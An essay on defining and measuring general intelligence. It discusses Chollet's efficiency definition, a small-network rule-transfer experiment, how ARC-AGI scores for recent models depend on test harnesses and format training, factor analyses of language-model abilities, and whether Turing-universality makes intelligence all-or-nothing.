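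Because the definition subtracts prior knowledge, it can also, oddly, rate the slower of two learners as more intelligent. A middle-aged engineer may learn a new design program faster than her teenage son because she knows what such programs are for. Her knowledge counts among her priors, so he could still come out as the more intelligent learner. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, makes the related objection that if children learn better than adults, this definition implies that human intelligence declines with age, which we don't normally think. Psychologists would find that less strange, since fluid intelligence does decline over most of adult life. The definition matches fluid intelligence fairly well but leaves out crystallized intelligence, which many people would also call intelligence.

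Chen further objects that machines can quickly memorize hundreds of thousands of items, which would make them far more intelligent than we are. But Chollet's formula divides by the information a system receives, not by the time it takes, so a machine scores low if it needs hundreds of thousands of examples where a person needs five. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whom Gurevich asked for his opinion, raised a more basic doubt. He granted that Chollet has a model but asked which real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. The everyday notion of intelligence is sprawling, he wrote, and parts of it, such as what IQ tests measure, seem inseparable from it. But the definition doesn't have to cover everything people call intelligence to distinguish a system that learns well from one that already knows a lot.

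#### Quick learners with low ceilings

Some learners start fast and then stop improving. Chen imagines a student who quickly learns the first 90 per cent of a subject, then slows down and is overtaken near the end by a classmate who was behind her. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment in which AI agents learned from experience at chess, Go and Hex (a board game in which players connect opposite sides). Measured at the point where each agent had made 90 per cent of its eventual improvement, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had gained 298 percentage points per thousand dollars spent on learning, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had gained 57. Yet Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level of play in the experiment. The efficiency figures depend on the companies' prices and on curves fitted to the results, so the researchers do not offer them as a general ranking of the models.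 The figures also measure efficiency in terms of money, whereas Chollet's ratio concerns information.

The skill threshold deals with part of this problem. If we set it at a level that both students reach, the fast starter scores higher. If we set it above the point where she stalls, she scores nothing on that task and her classmate scores higher. Chollet's definition therefore gives no credit for quick learning that falls short of the threshold. But it can rank the same two learners in opposite orders depending on where the threshold is, so we can't say which of them is more intelligent until we set it.

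#### The cost of computing

The main formula doesn't count how much computing a program uses. A program could look at three examples of a puzzle, try a billion possible rules and keep the one that fits. It would score well because it used very little experience, though most people would call this a brute-force search. Chollet listed computing, time, energy and risk as factors that a fuller version might include. These factors can make a large difference. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts at the ARC puzzles, found that systems of similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

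Later researchers have tried to fill this gap in different ways. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a measure that compares the improvement in competence with the data, energy, development and elapsed time it required, and counts the improvement only while the system keeps itself in working order. The measure suits animals, which have to stay alive while they learn. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes the newest of the ARC tests, counts only the moves a player needs in an unfamiliar game. This makes it easy to compare people with machines, but it doesn't limit how long a machine can compute between moves. To combine everything into one score, we would also have to decide how much electricity is equivalent to one additional example, and no theory of intelligence provides a way to do that.

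#### Finished programs

A chess program that never changes scores zero by Chollet's formula, even if it beats every human player. Its priors already contain the solution to chess, so under the stricter version of the formula, chess requires no generalization from it, and it never reaches the skill threshold on any other task. Chollet would accept this result because he credits such a program's play to its makers.

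A finished program with a wider range is harder to judge. A program might read the rules of any board game and play well at once, even though nobody can alter its code and it forgets each game when the next begins. It seems not to learn, yet it seems to deserve a better score than the chess program. It may well get one, because the state of a system in Chollet's scheme can include its temporary memory. Reading the rules then counts as training, and the plan of play that the program forms is its skill program. Similarly, H.M. could score well on tasks that fit within one sitting but would score poorly on most tasks that take a month. Whether a system "no longer learns" therefore depends on how long a change must last to count as learning.

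### An experiment with small rule-based worlds

Chollet holds that the difficulty of a new case depends on what the system has encountered before. Researchers can test this part of his idea without any uncomputable quantities by directly varying what the system encounters first. Gangloff and Hůla (2026) did so in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, using puzzles that resemble Sudoku.

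Each puzzle is a six-by-six grid in which every row and column must contain the numbers 1 to 6 once. A "world" adds two to four further rules from a pool of 49. For example, one rule requires cells a chess knight's move apart to differ, and another requires each number in row 6 to be three higher than the one above it in row 1, wrapping from 6 back to 1. Gangloff and Hůla trained a small neural network on 500 such worlds, with 2,000 puzzles from each, and tested it on puzzles that were new in different ways. One version of the network received a short symbolic description of the extra rules, and a second received two solved grids from the same world. A third received neither and had to guess the rules from the numbers already in the puzzle. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each version completed without error.

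| What was new in the test | No information | Description | Two solved grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The combination of familiar rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| A pairing of rules never seen together | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule, with related rules in training | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| A rule, with no related rules in training | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

The network handled new combinations of familiar rules with almost no difficulty, as long as it had information about the rules. It did much worse when the test paired rules from two groups that had never appeared together in training, even though it had been trained on every rule.

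The last two rows of the table concern the same test puzzles and the same new rules, each of which links two columns of the grid. In the harder condition, the training worlds included rules that linked two rows but none that linked two columns. In the easier one, 228 of the 500 training worlds contained a rule linking columns, though never one of the rules in the test. When the network was shown solved grids, its accuracy was 65.0 per cent in the harder condition and 90.8 per cent in the easier one. The test rules were absent from training in both conditions, so knowing that a test is new isn't enough to judge how much a system has generalized. We also have to know how similar its training was to the test, which is why Chollet defines generalization difficulty relative to the curriculum.

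When training included no related rules, the network given a correct description scored 17.5 percentage points lower than the one given no information. The same thing happened in six further sets of training and test worlds. Gangloff and Hůla suggest that the network had come to depend on the description. Because it always received the rules, it never had to learn to work them out from the grid, and so had no other method when it couldn't interpret the description. A further test supports this. When they blanked out the description for a random half of the training puzzles, accuracy on the hardest test rose from 34.6 to 58.8 per cent, above the 52.1 per cent of the network that received no information. They did not examine the network's internal workings, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

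Gangloff and Hůla measured accuracy after a fixed course of training, not how efficiently the network learned, and they did not calculate Chollet's ratio. They tested one type of small network on one family of puzzles. On familiar rules, the advantage of descriptions over solved grids depended on how long they trained the network. They say the first three kinds of novelty fall within what Chollet calls local generalization, where new cases come from a known range, and that a new rule is only a small step beyond it.

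They also varied the number of training worlds that contained a related rule. With 0, 5, 25, 100 and 228 such worlds, the network that saw solved grids completed 65.0, 70.0, 77.0, 86.6 and 90.8 per cent of the test puzzles, respectively. At least for this network, the ability to cope with an unfamiliar rule grew with each increase in related worlds and did not appear at a single point.

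## Stored knowledge and new learning in current AI systems

When a language model answers correctly, we usually can't tell how much of the answer it worked out and how much it had stored from training. Gangloff and Hůla knew every rule their small network was trained on, but nobody has a list of the rules in a commercial model's training text, which includes a large part of everything people have put online. A question that seems new to the person asking it may closely resemble something in that text.

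### The template hypothesis

In 2023 Thane Ruthenis, who thinks that general intelligence is all or nothing, described how a language model could seem to reason without being able to solve any new kind of problem. His example is an arithmetic problem in which a variable called "vulpnftj" has the value −1. Models gave the right answer, 2, although it is very unlikely that anyone had used that string as a variable before. Ruthenis suggests that training leaves a model with something like a form that has blanks for a variable's name and value. On this account, the model can fill in a new name and value and calculate the answer, but it can use the new information only in a way its training prepared it for.

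Ruthenis thinks models do everything this way. The template for variables would sit below one for arithmetic equations, which would sit below one for equations of any sort, with one for mathematical reasoning near the top. Physics, philosophy and literary analysis would have similar trees. If someone asks for thoughts on the meaning of life in the manner of Genghis Khan, the model combines what it has stored about him and about the philosophy of his century. Templates can be combined in so many ways that almost any request fits some combination. But only training can add a template, and training ends before the public uses the model. If he is right, these models have a great deal of crystallized intelligence and no fluid intelligence.

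He saw that this would be hard to test. A model that plays a newly invented game well may have been trained on many similar games, and a sufficiently abstract template would cover the new one too. He accepted that a large enough stock of templates might amount to general intelligence, though he thought this a very inefficient way to reach it. His example of conclusive proof was inventing a new field of science on request. Because the hypothesis can explain any success short of that, it predicts very little about any particular test. It is more useful if we take it to imply that models should do much worse as problems become less like those common in their training.

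Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried something close to this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* They took familiar tasks and changed one assumption in each. For example, models had to add numbers in base nine or judge chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped places. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, did considerably worse on the altered tasks than on the usual ones, but mostly still better than chance. Its performance depended heavily on how common a task was, as the hypothesis predicts, but it also had some ability to adapt.

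### How the ARC tests limit the use of knowledge

Chollet designed the ARC tests so that a large store of knowledge would help little. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that puzzles in written English would favour people and machines that already knew English. The puzzles therefore assume only core knowledge, and each has its own rule, which the test-taker must find.

In the first version, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), every puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one more grid whose partner is missing. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair shows green lines on a black background, and the second is identical except that every black area enclosed by green has turned yellow. The test-taker has to work out this rule from the examples and produce the missing grid with every cell correct. Most people see the rule within seconds, and the next puzzle has a different one.

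Human scores on ARC-AGI-1 depend on who takes it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports scores of 97 and 98 per cent for two people. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave the public puzzles to 1,729 people online, who averaged 76 per cent on the easier set and 64 per cent on the harder one. The test was also easier for simple programs than Chollet had intended. In a 2020 competition, entries that mostly searched through huge numbers of candidate rules solved about half of the private puzzles between them.

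ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but uses puzzles that are harder to solve with such searches, for example because several rules interact or one part of the grid determines which rule applies in another. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on over 400 people and kept the puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts. The average person solved about 60 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to find out by experiment what its actions do and what counts as winning. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Later levels of a game combine its mechanics in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games with 183 levels in total, 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for its evaluations, and 55 private games for competitions.

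A player's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes, and later levels count for more. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it on a first encounter. Above the baseline, the credit for a level falls with the square of the number of actions. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 receives (20/40)² = 0.25 of the credit.

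*ARC-AGI-3* states that humans can solve all of the environments, but in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimate from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. A person can play quite competently and still score this low, since someone who completes every level but takes 50 per cent more actions than the baseline gets only 44 per cent.

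### The scores and what lies behind them

AI models went from low to high scores on each version of the ARC-AGI test in turn, and faster each time. On ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024. At the end of that year, OpenAI's experimental o3-preview scored 75 per cent at $200 a puzzle and 88 per cent at over $1,000 a puzzle, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). The same post reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5 per cent on that test. On ARC-AGI-3, every leading model scored below 1 per cent in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent in September.

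Astra has two scores because ARC Prize ran it in two harnesses. A harness is the software that feeds a model the game and carries out its moves. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its private reasoning, which a model produces before it acts and outsiders cannot read. When the record of a game grew too long, this harness condensed it so that Astra could keep using its earlier work. The figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

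OpenAI had raised the issue in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games. It found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced only about a sixth as much text. In the official harness, Sol was rather like H.M., because it could reason about what was in front of it but lost its conclusions as soon as it had acted on them.

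According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of score, but still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

The choice of harness affects a model's score more than how long the model thinks. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra, with its reasoning effort set to "none", scored 96.7 per cent in the provider's harness, 34 points above its best result in the standard one. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, because the two scores came from different harnesses. In the same harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent.

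The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the provider's harness seems fairer for testing whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because the people who set the baseline also remembered what they had been thinking a moment before. In the provider's harness, at the maximum effort setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game assuming 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

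ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems, and says they still do compared with brute-force methods. But it reports "a more binary-like pattern" in leading models, which generally play about as efficiently as a person once they have understood a game's mechanics. This pattern applies to individual games, so a model could still understand few or many of them.

#### Did Astra solve new problems?

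Astra's notes partly show how it learned. It made up a shorthand for each game. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to record planned changes to two coloured mechanisms. In another harness, called PRO-LONG, it could also run code. There it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze of tu93, then added programs to fight, to predict the patrols, and to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

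These programs are evidence against the template hypothesis, which says that an AI model cannot add to its stock of templates after training. Astra had no stored model of tu93 but built a working one while playing the game. Ruthenis could answer that Astra only combined familiar parts, namely mazes, patrols and search algorithms, but people also solve new problems this way. If recombining familiar parts can produce an accurate account of a game whose rules nobody has explained, then it achieves much of what psychologists mean by fluid intelligence. The claim that AI models have no fluid intelligence has become hard to defend, though they might have less than their scores suggest.

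The main reason for thinking so is that companies can train models for the format. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on three-quarters of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. In December 2025 ARC Prize reported that it had presented puzzles to Gemini 3 Deep Think as bare grids of digits, without mentioning ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to the digits by the colours that ARC assigns to them. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. The model may not have seen the test puzzles themselves, but its training had evidently covered the format.

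Format training can achieve a lot even without general ability. *ARC Prize 2025* describes networks with only 7 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that performed competitively on the puzzles with no prior training on language. Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025), which introduced one of them, reports 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. That is several times GPT-4o's score, but the network cannot hold a conversation or do anything else outside the types of puzzle it trained on.

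It is unclear how much of Astra's result comes from practice on similar games. Its makers had been able to study 25 public games since March and could have produced many more like them. Practice can't have supplied the answers to the semi-private games, because ARC Prize does not release those games, so Astra at least applied what it knew to games it had not played. What Chollet calls the generalization difficulty of those games depends on Astra's training, which outsiders can't inspect, so they can't tell how far Astra had to generalize.

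Results from autumn 2026 show that scores on the earlier tests are of little use for predicting performance on the latest one. The table gives percentage scores for some of the models in ARC Prize's *Results* as of late November.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
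| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.44 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.09 |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

GPT-6's score matches its run in the provider's harness, while GPT-5.6's comes from the standard one, so the last column mixes test conditions. Even so, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small are almost level on the first two tests and 70 points apart on the third. If the grid puzzles measured a general ability to solve new problems, we would expect Inkling to do better at the games. Perhaps its makers trained it for puzzles and not for games. But the games also require exploration and a long memory, which may explain the gap. A difference in harness could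 also account for part of it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid games. ARC Prize agrees that Astra can build a working model of an unfamiliar environment and pursue goals in it without instructions, and calls the result a step change. It does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals while most of the world does not. The games also sample few of the skills that people can acquire. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended invention.

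### One general factor across many models

A single test can mislead in this way because a company may have trained a model for it. Researchers have therefore also looked for patterns across many tests, using the method Spearman used to arrive at *g*. They test AI models instead of people and check whether models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

Language models that score well on one test have a strong tendency to score well on others. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed the scores of 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another. One factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variance, far more than *g* typically does in people. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, then analysed 591 models' scores on 12 tests chosen to match abilities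 that psychologists recognise, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. They again found a general factor, along with a smaller one that combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing. Models with more parameters scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) reached a different result in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. Three factors fitted the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one factor did. The three factors, which the researchers named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, together explained most of the variance. They also differed in how they related to a model's size and to whether the model had been trained to follow instructions. One of the researchers was Andrew Conway, a proponent of Process Overlap Theory.

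The number of factors depends partly on which models are analyzed. A leaderboard with hundreds of entries includes many small models that do badly at everything, which makes any general factor look stronger. Similarly, if toddlers and adults took the same tests, *g* would explain far more of the variance than it does among adults alone. Many entries are also variants of the same few models, so 1,232 entries provide fewer than 1,232 independent cases.

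Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, reserve the word "intelligence" for the capacity to achieve novel goals, and call success at things a system has trained on "achievement" or "expertise". Ilić and Gignac leave open which of these their general factor reflects. The factor shows that models' abilities rise and fall together, but stored knowledge alone could produce that pattern. If a group of models could only recall what they had stored, and the larger ones had stored more about every subject, their scores would show a strong general factor even though none of them could learn anything.

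### A reasoner without the facts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks it would help to separate thinking from stored knowledge by removing most of the knowledge from models. In 2025 he proposed a "cognitive core", a small model that would be good at thinking and using tools, at the expense of encyclopaedic knowledge. It would vaguely recognise William the Conqueror's name, for example, but would have to look up the date his reign ended, 9 September 1087. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that October, he argued that memorized facts hold current models back, because a model that can recall something has less need to think. He regards people's poor memorization as an advantage because it forces them to look for general patterns.

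Nobody has built such a core, and the proposal depends on the facts and the thinking being separable. The tiny ARC networks suggest that some reasoning needs no facts about the world, but their reasoning is extremely narrow. Evidence from the amnesic patients who learned best when new names drew on what they already knew suggests that the two are harder to separate. Karpathy doesn't expect to remove all the facts, because a core needs enough knowledge to recognise what it should look up. He guessed that even a good core would need about a billion parameters.

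Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Patel a month later that a human is not an AGI by the usual standard, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He would like to build a system that resembles a very bright fifteen-year-old, who knows little but can go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He compared current models to a student who has practised competitive programming for ten thousand hours and memorized every technique. He thought a second student who did nearly as well after a hundred hours would probably have the better career.

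Sutskever's comparison restates Chollet's argument about skill gained through extensive training, and it supports the view that models know a great deal but learn poorly. ARC-AGI-3 appeared after he spoke, and Astra's results on it make it less plausible that models learn poorly, because Astra needed fewer actions on most levels than a typical person who completed them. These results don't show how much training a model needs before it can learn this quickly. They also measure learning within a game, while Sutskever was thinking of someone who gets better at a job over months.

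### What models learn in a session and what they keep

A company normally freezes a model's parameters before releasing it. What the model learns in use stays in its context window, the text it can process at once, and is lost when the session ends unless other software saves it.

Within the context window, models can learn a fair amount. Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 describes a test with Kalamang, a language of New Guinea that has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Engineers gave the model a grammar book, a word list and several hundred translated sentences, and it translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all of the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences and very little from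 its explanations of grammar. The models tested in that study had learned something new, but more by imitating examples than by applying rules.

The simplest way to keep such learning is to save notes and put them into the next session. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, by Agno, a company that sells software for AI agents, reports that Google's Gemini Flash scored 37.33 on the public games without notes. With notes from runs by GPT-5.6, it scored 96.42 and produced a third as much text. Agno ran the test itself, on games that anyone can study. The result also illustrates why Chollet subtracts prior knowledge. The notes made Gemini Flash far more skilled but no better at learning, because another model had done the exploring.

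Notes suit facts and procedures that a model can put into words. They help less with anything like a chess master's feel for a position, which comes from years of play. Learning that probably requires changing the model's parameters. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of change in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. Their model read a passage, wrote out some of its implications, and trained on what it had written. It learned by trial and error which kinds of training material helped most. It could then answer 47 per cent of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. However, when it trained on one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

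This loss of old learning to new is a long-standing problem with neural networks, and it is one reason companies still retrain models in large batches. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz et al., 2025) compares language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, the condition H.M. had. The difficulty his case raised for defining general intelligence applies here too. If a system only has to handle a new domain for the length of a session, Astra's results count strongly in its favour. If the learning must last, they count for less, because most of what Astra retains is in files that other software keeps for it. H.M. could also have kept a diary, but he would have had to reread it every morning, and he could not have learned a trade from it.

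## The argument from universal computation

Test scores are poor evidence that general intelligence differs in kind from narrower abilities, so people who believe it does rely mostly on theoretical arguments. René Descartes made an early one in 1637. In the *Discourse on the Method*, he called reason "a universal instrument" that is useful in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a separate arrangement of its parts for each action. He concluded that no machine could in practice have enough arrangements to handle everything people can.

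Descartes expected machines to beat people at some tasks, but he didn't think this showed that they had reason. A clock made of wheels and springs measures time better than we do, and some animals are more skilful than we are at particular things but hopeless at others. He took this unevenness as a sign that animals act from the arrangement of their organs and not from reason. Even the dullest person can put words together to express a thought, which he believed no animal could do, so he treated reason as something a creature either has or lacks.

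He was wrong to think that machines need new parts for each new task. A modern computer needs only a new program. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that could do the work of every other computing machine, and it became the favourite example of people who hold the all-or-nothing view.

### What Turing-completeness is

Turing-completeness is also called computational universality, because a system that has it can run any program. A system without it may be unable even to check whether brackets match, as they do in "(()())" but not in "(()". Suppose a machine reads brackets one at a time and has ten internal states but no other memory. We run it eleven times, giving it one opening bracket the first time, two the second, and so on up to eleven. Because it has only ten states, at least two of these runs, say those with four and nine brackets, must leave it in the same state.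 If four closing brackets follow, it will give the same answer in both cases, although the brackets match only in the first. Extra states allow deeper nesting, but any fixed number of states will be too few at some depth. A machine with unlimited memory can keep count, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket.

A Turing machine has a fixed table of rules and an endless tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol on one square, then follows the rule for that symbol and its current state, which determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can do whatever any other Turing machine would do if a description of that machine is written on their tape. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) uses a universal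 machine with only 15 states and two symbols. Under its first rule, if the machine is in state A and reads a 0, it leaves the 0, moves one square right and enters state B. The table has fewer than thirty other rules.

Even simpler systems can be universal. Rule 110 operates on a row of black and white cells. At each step, a white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. All other cells stay as they are. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that this rule can carry out any computation from a suitable starting row, although, as Schuurmans mentions, the starting pattern must be infinitely long. Some universal computers have only one instruction, which subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) remarks that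 Turing-completeness is not very hard to achieve and that most general-purpose programming languages have it.

As far as anyone knows, no computer can compute anything that a universal computer can't. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out every procedure that a person could carry out by following exact rules. Nobody can prove this, because "following exact rules" is an informal idea. But mathematicians have proposed many other definitions of such procedures, and none has included a procedure that Turing's leaves out.

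### From computation to understanding

The argument for a difference in kind goes as follows:

1. Computational universality is all or nothing.
2. A person with pencil and paper has it.
3. A computation can model whatever anyone can understand.
4. So a person can in principle understand anything that can be understood, and a system short of universality is different in kind.

Ruthenis and the physicist David Deutsch reason this way, though each adds a further requirement. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has also compared the brain to a Turing machine. The argument appeals partly because it would explain why a species that evolved to hunt and gather can do quantum mechanics.

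Universality is all or nothing, because a system either can simulate every Turing machine or cannot. But systems that lack it fall into several grades of computational power, some much closer to universality than others. A machine with a single counter can check brackets nested to any depth, which no machine with only a fixed number of states can do. A machine whose memory is proportional to the length of the problem can do more than the single-counter machine, but it is still not universal.

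### Finite brains and extra paper

Turing modelled his machine on a human clerk who follows written rules and has plenty of paper. Anyone who can read the table of a universal machine can carry out its steps by hand, so people seem to be universal too.

Strictly speaking, no brain or computer is universal, because each can store only a finite amount. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 2 to the power of 137 billion possible states, so there is some depth of nested brackets it could not handle. Defenders of the argument reply that we can always add memory, and that running out of it is a limit of quantity. A clerk who runs out of paper can fetch more and keep following the same rules, whereas extra paper doesn't extend a printed multiplication table until somebody works out more answers. The limit also has little practical effect. A counter with 300 binary digits can count past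 the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will ever write brackets nested too deeply for the laptop.

This is a good reply for computers, but it weakens the claim about people. A person is universal only together with the paper, and a limit of quantity may still put most computations permanently out of reach. The reply also counts people with badly impaired learning as universal. H.M. could presumably have worked through the table of a universal machine if he had the rules in front of him and wrote down the current state after each step, because he wouldn't have needed to remember the previous step. He would then have been as universal as anyone else, although he could hardly learn a new word. Universality therefore doesn't guarantee general intelligence if general intelligence includes lasting learning.

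### Modelling something without understanding it

There are good reasons to think that a computation can model whatever we can understand. As far as physicists know, a computer could simulate the known laws of nature to any accuracy, and people can write their explanations down as strings of symbols. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) argues that if a computer can reason at all, then any universal machine can too. This follows, but philosophers have long disputed whether a computer running the right program would really understand anything, and the Church–Turing thesis doesn't settle that question.

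A system can model something without understanding it. Suppose a very patient seven-year-old has the instruction table of a universal machine, a huge roll of paper and a coded program that calculates how electrons behave in a transistor. If she lives long enough and makes no mistakes, she will write down the right answer. But she won't know what an electron is, or even that her marks had anything to do with electrons. If she instead ran a program that simulates a physicist, the simulated physicist might understand transistors, but she still wouldn't.

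People can also understand things that they can't compute. Mathematicians know why perfect play in chess must always lead to the same result, but nobody has been able to calculate whether that result is a win for one side or a draw. To conclude that a person can understand anything, we would need to assume that whoever can run a model of something can also come to understand it, and the theory of computation gives us no reason to assume this.

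### Finding the right program

The low threshold for universality is a bigger problem for the argument than the finite size of brains. An ordinary laptop is as universal as a person with a pencil, yet hardly anyone thinks it is generally intelligent. Engineers first built universal computers in the middle of the twentieth century, and those machines could do nothing until somebody programmed them.

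A laptop runs whatever program we give it, but someone first has to work out which program would solve the problem. The laptop could in principle try every possible program in turn, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, strings of just 1,000 binary digits, which is the length of about 125 characters of text. Many of these programs would run forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Anything that finds useful programs in a reasonable time must therefore take shortcuts, and a shortcut that works for one kind of problem may be useless for another. One system may have good shortcuts for more kinds of problem than another, or need fewer examples to find a program that works. Chollet's measure of intelligence describes such differences, which are matters of degree.

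A system isn't necessarily universal just because its hardware or materials are. A chess engine runs on a universal computer, but the engine isn't universal, because no sequence of chess moves will make it do accounting. A dog's brain may be similar. Neurons can act as logic gates, so something made of dog neurons could probably compute anything, but the dog can't rearrange its own neurons to do so.

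### Universality proofs for language models

Language models are a useful test of the argument because researchers have proved that some are universal. Most language models are transformers, neural networks that read text and predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A transformer can write out intermediate steps and read them back, so its text can serve as the tape of a Turing machine.

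The best-known proof that transformers are Turing-complete is by Jorge Pérez and colleagues, who first published it in 2019. *Transformers and Turing Machines*, a set of lecture slides by Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), gives the conditions under which the result holds. The transformer has to write intermediate steps and keep track of the position of each token. It also has to attend only to the most relevant earlier tokens, whereas real models spread their attention over all of them. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) lists a further assumption, that the numbers inside the network can have as many digits as necessary. Real models round their numbers to a fixed length.

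#### Proofs that need a larger model for each problem

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most of these proofs use a larger transformer for each longer problem, rather than a single model for all of them. In nearly all the proofs they survey, the context window grows with the problem, and in most of them the precision of the numbers grows too. We could "solve" the bracket problem in the same way by building a machine with more states for each extra level of nesting, but no single machine would handle every depth.

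Cui and colleagues show that a fixed model's computational power depends mainly on the harness, including what the harness does when the text no longer fits in the window. If the harness replaces old text with a summary, the system has a fixed number of states and cannot check brackets that may be nested to unlimited depth. If it adds each new token to the end of the text and moves the window along by one token, the system has as much memory as the original problem takes up. If the model can read and write an external memory freely, the system can be universal. A harness that runs Python code is universal whatever the model does, because Python itself is universal.

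GPT-6 Astra did best on ARC-AGI-3 in the harness that condensed long records. If that harness kept no other growing record, then by this analysis the system was not strictly universal, yet it still worked out unfamiliar games.

#### Universal models that are not very capable

Schuurmans avoided the problem of growing models by connecting a fixed one, Google's Flan-U-PaLM, to an external memory. He wrote prompts for the rules of the 15-state machine and checked all 29 possible cases. The model got every one right, so the combined system was universal. Yet he reports that the model's behaviour was brittle, and that he could not get it to reliably handle "if, then, else" instructions, which beginners learn in the first week of a programming course.

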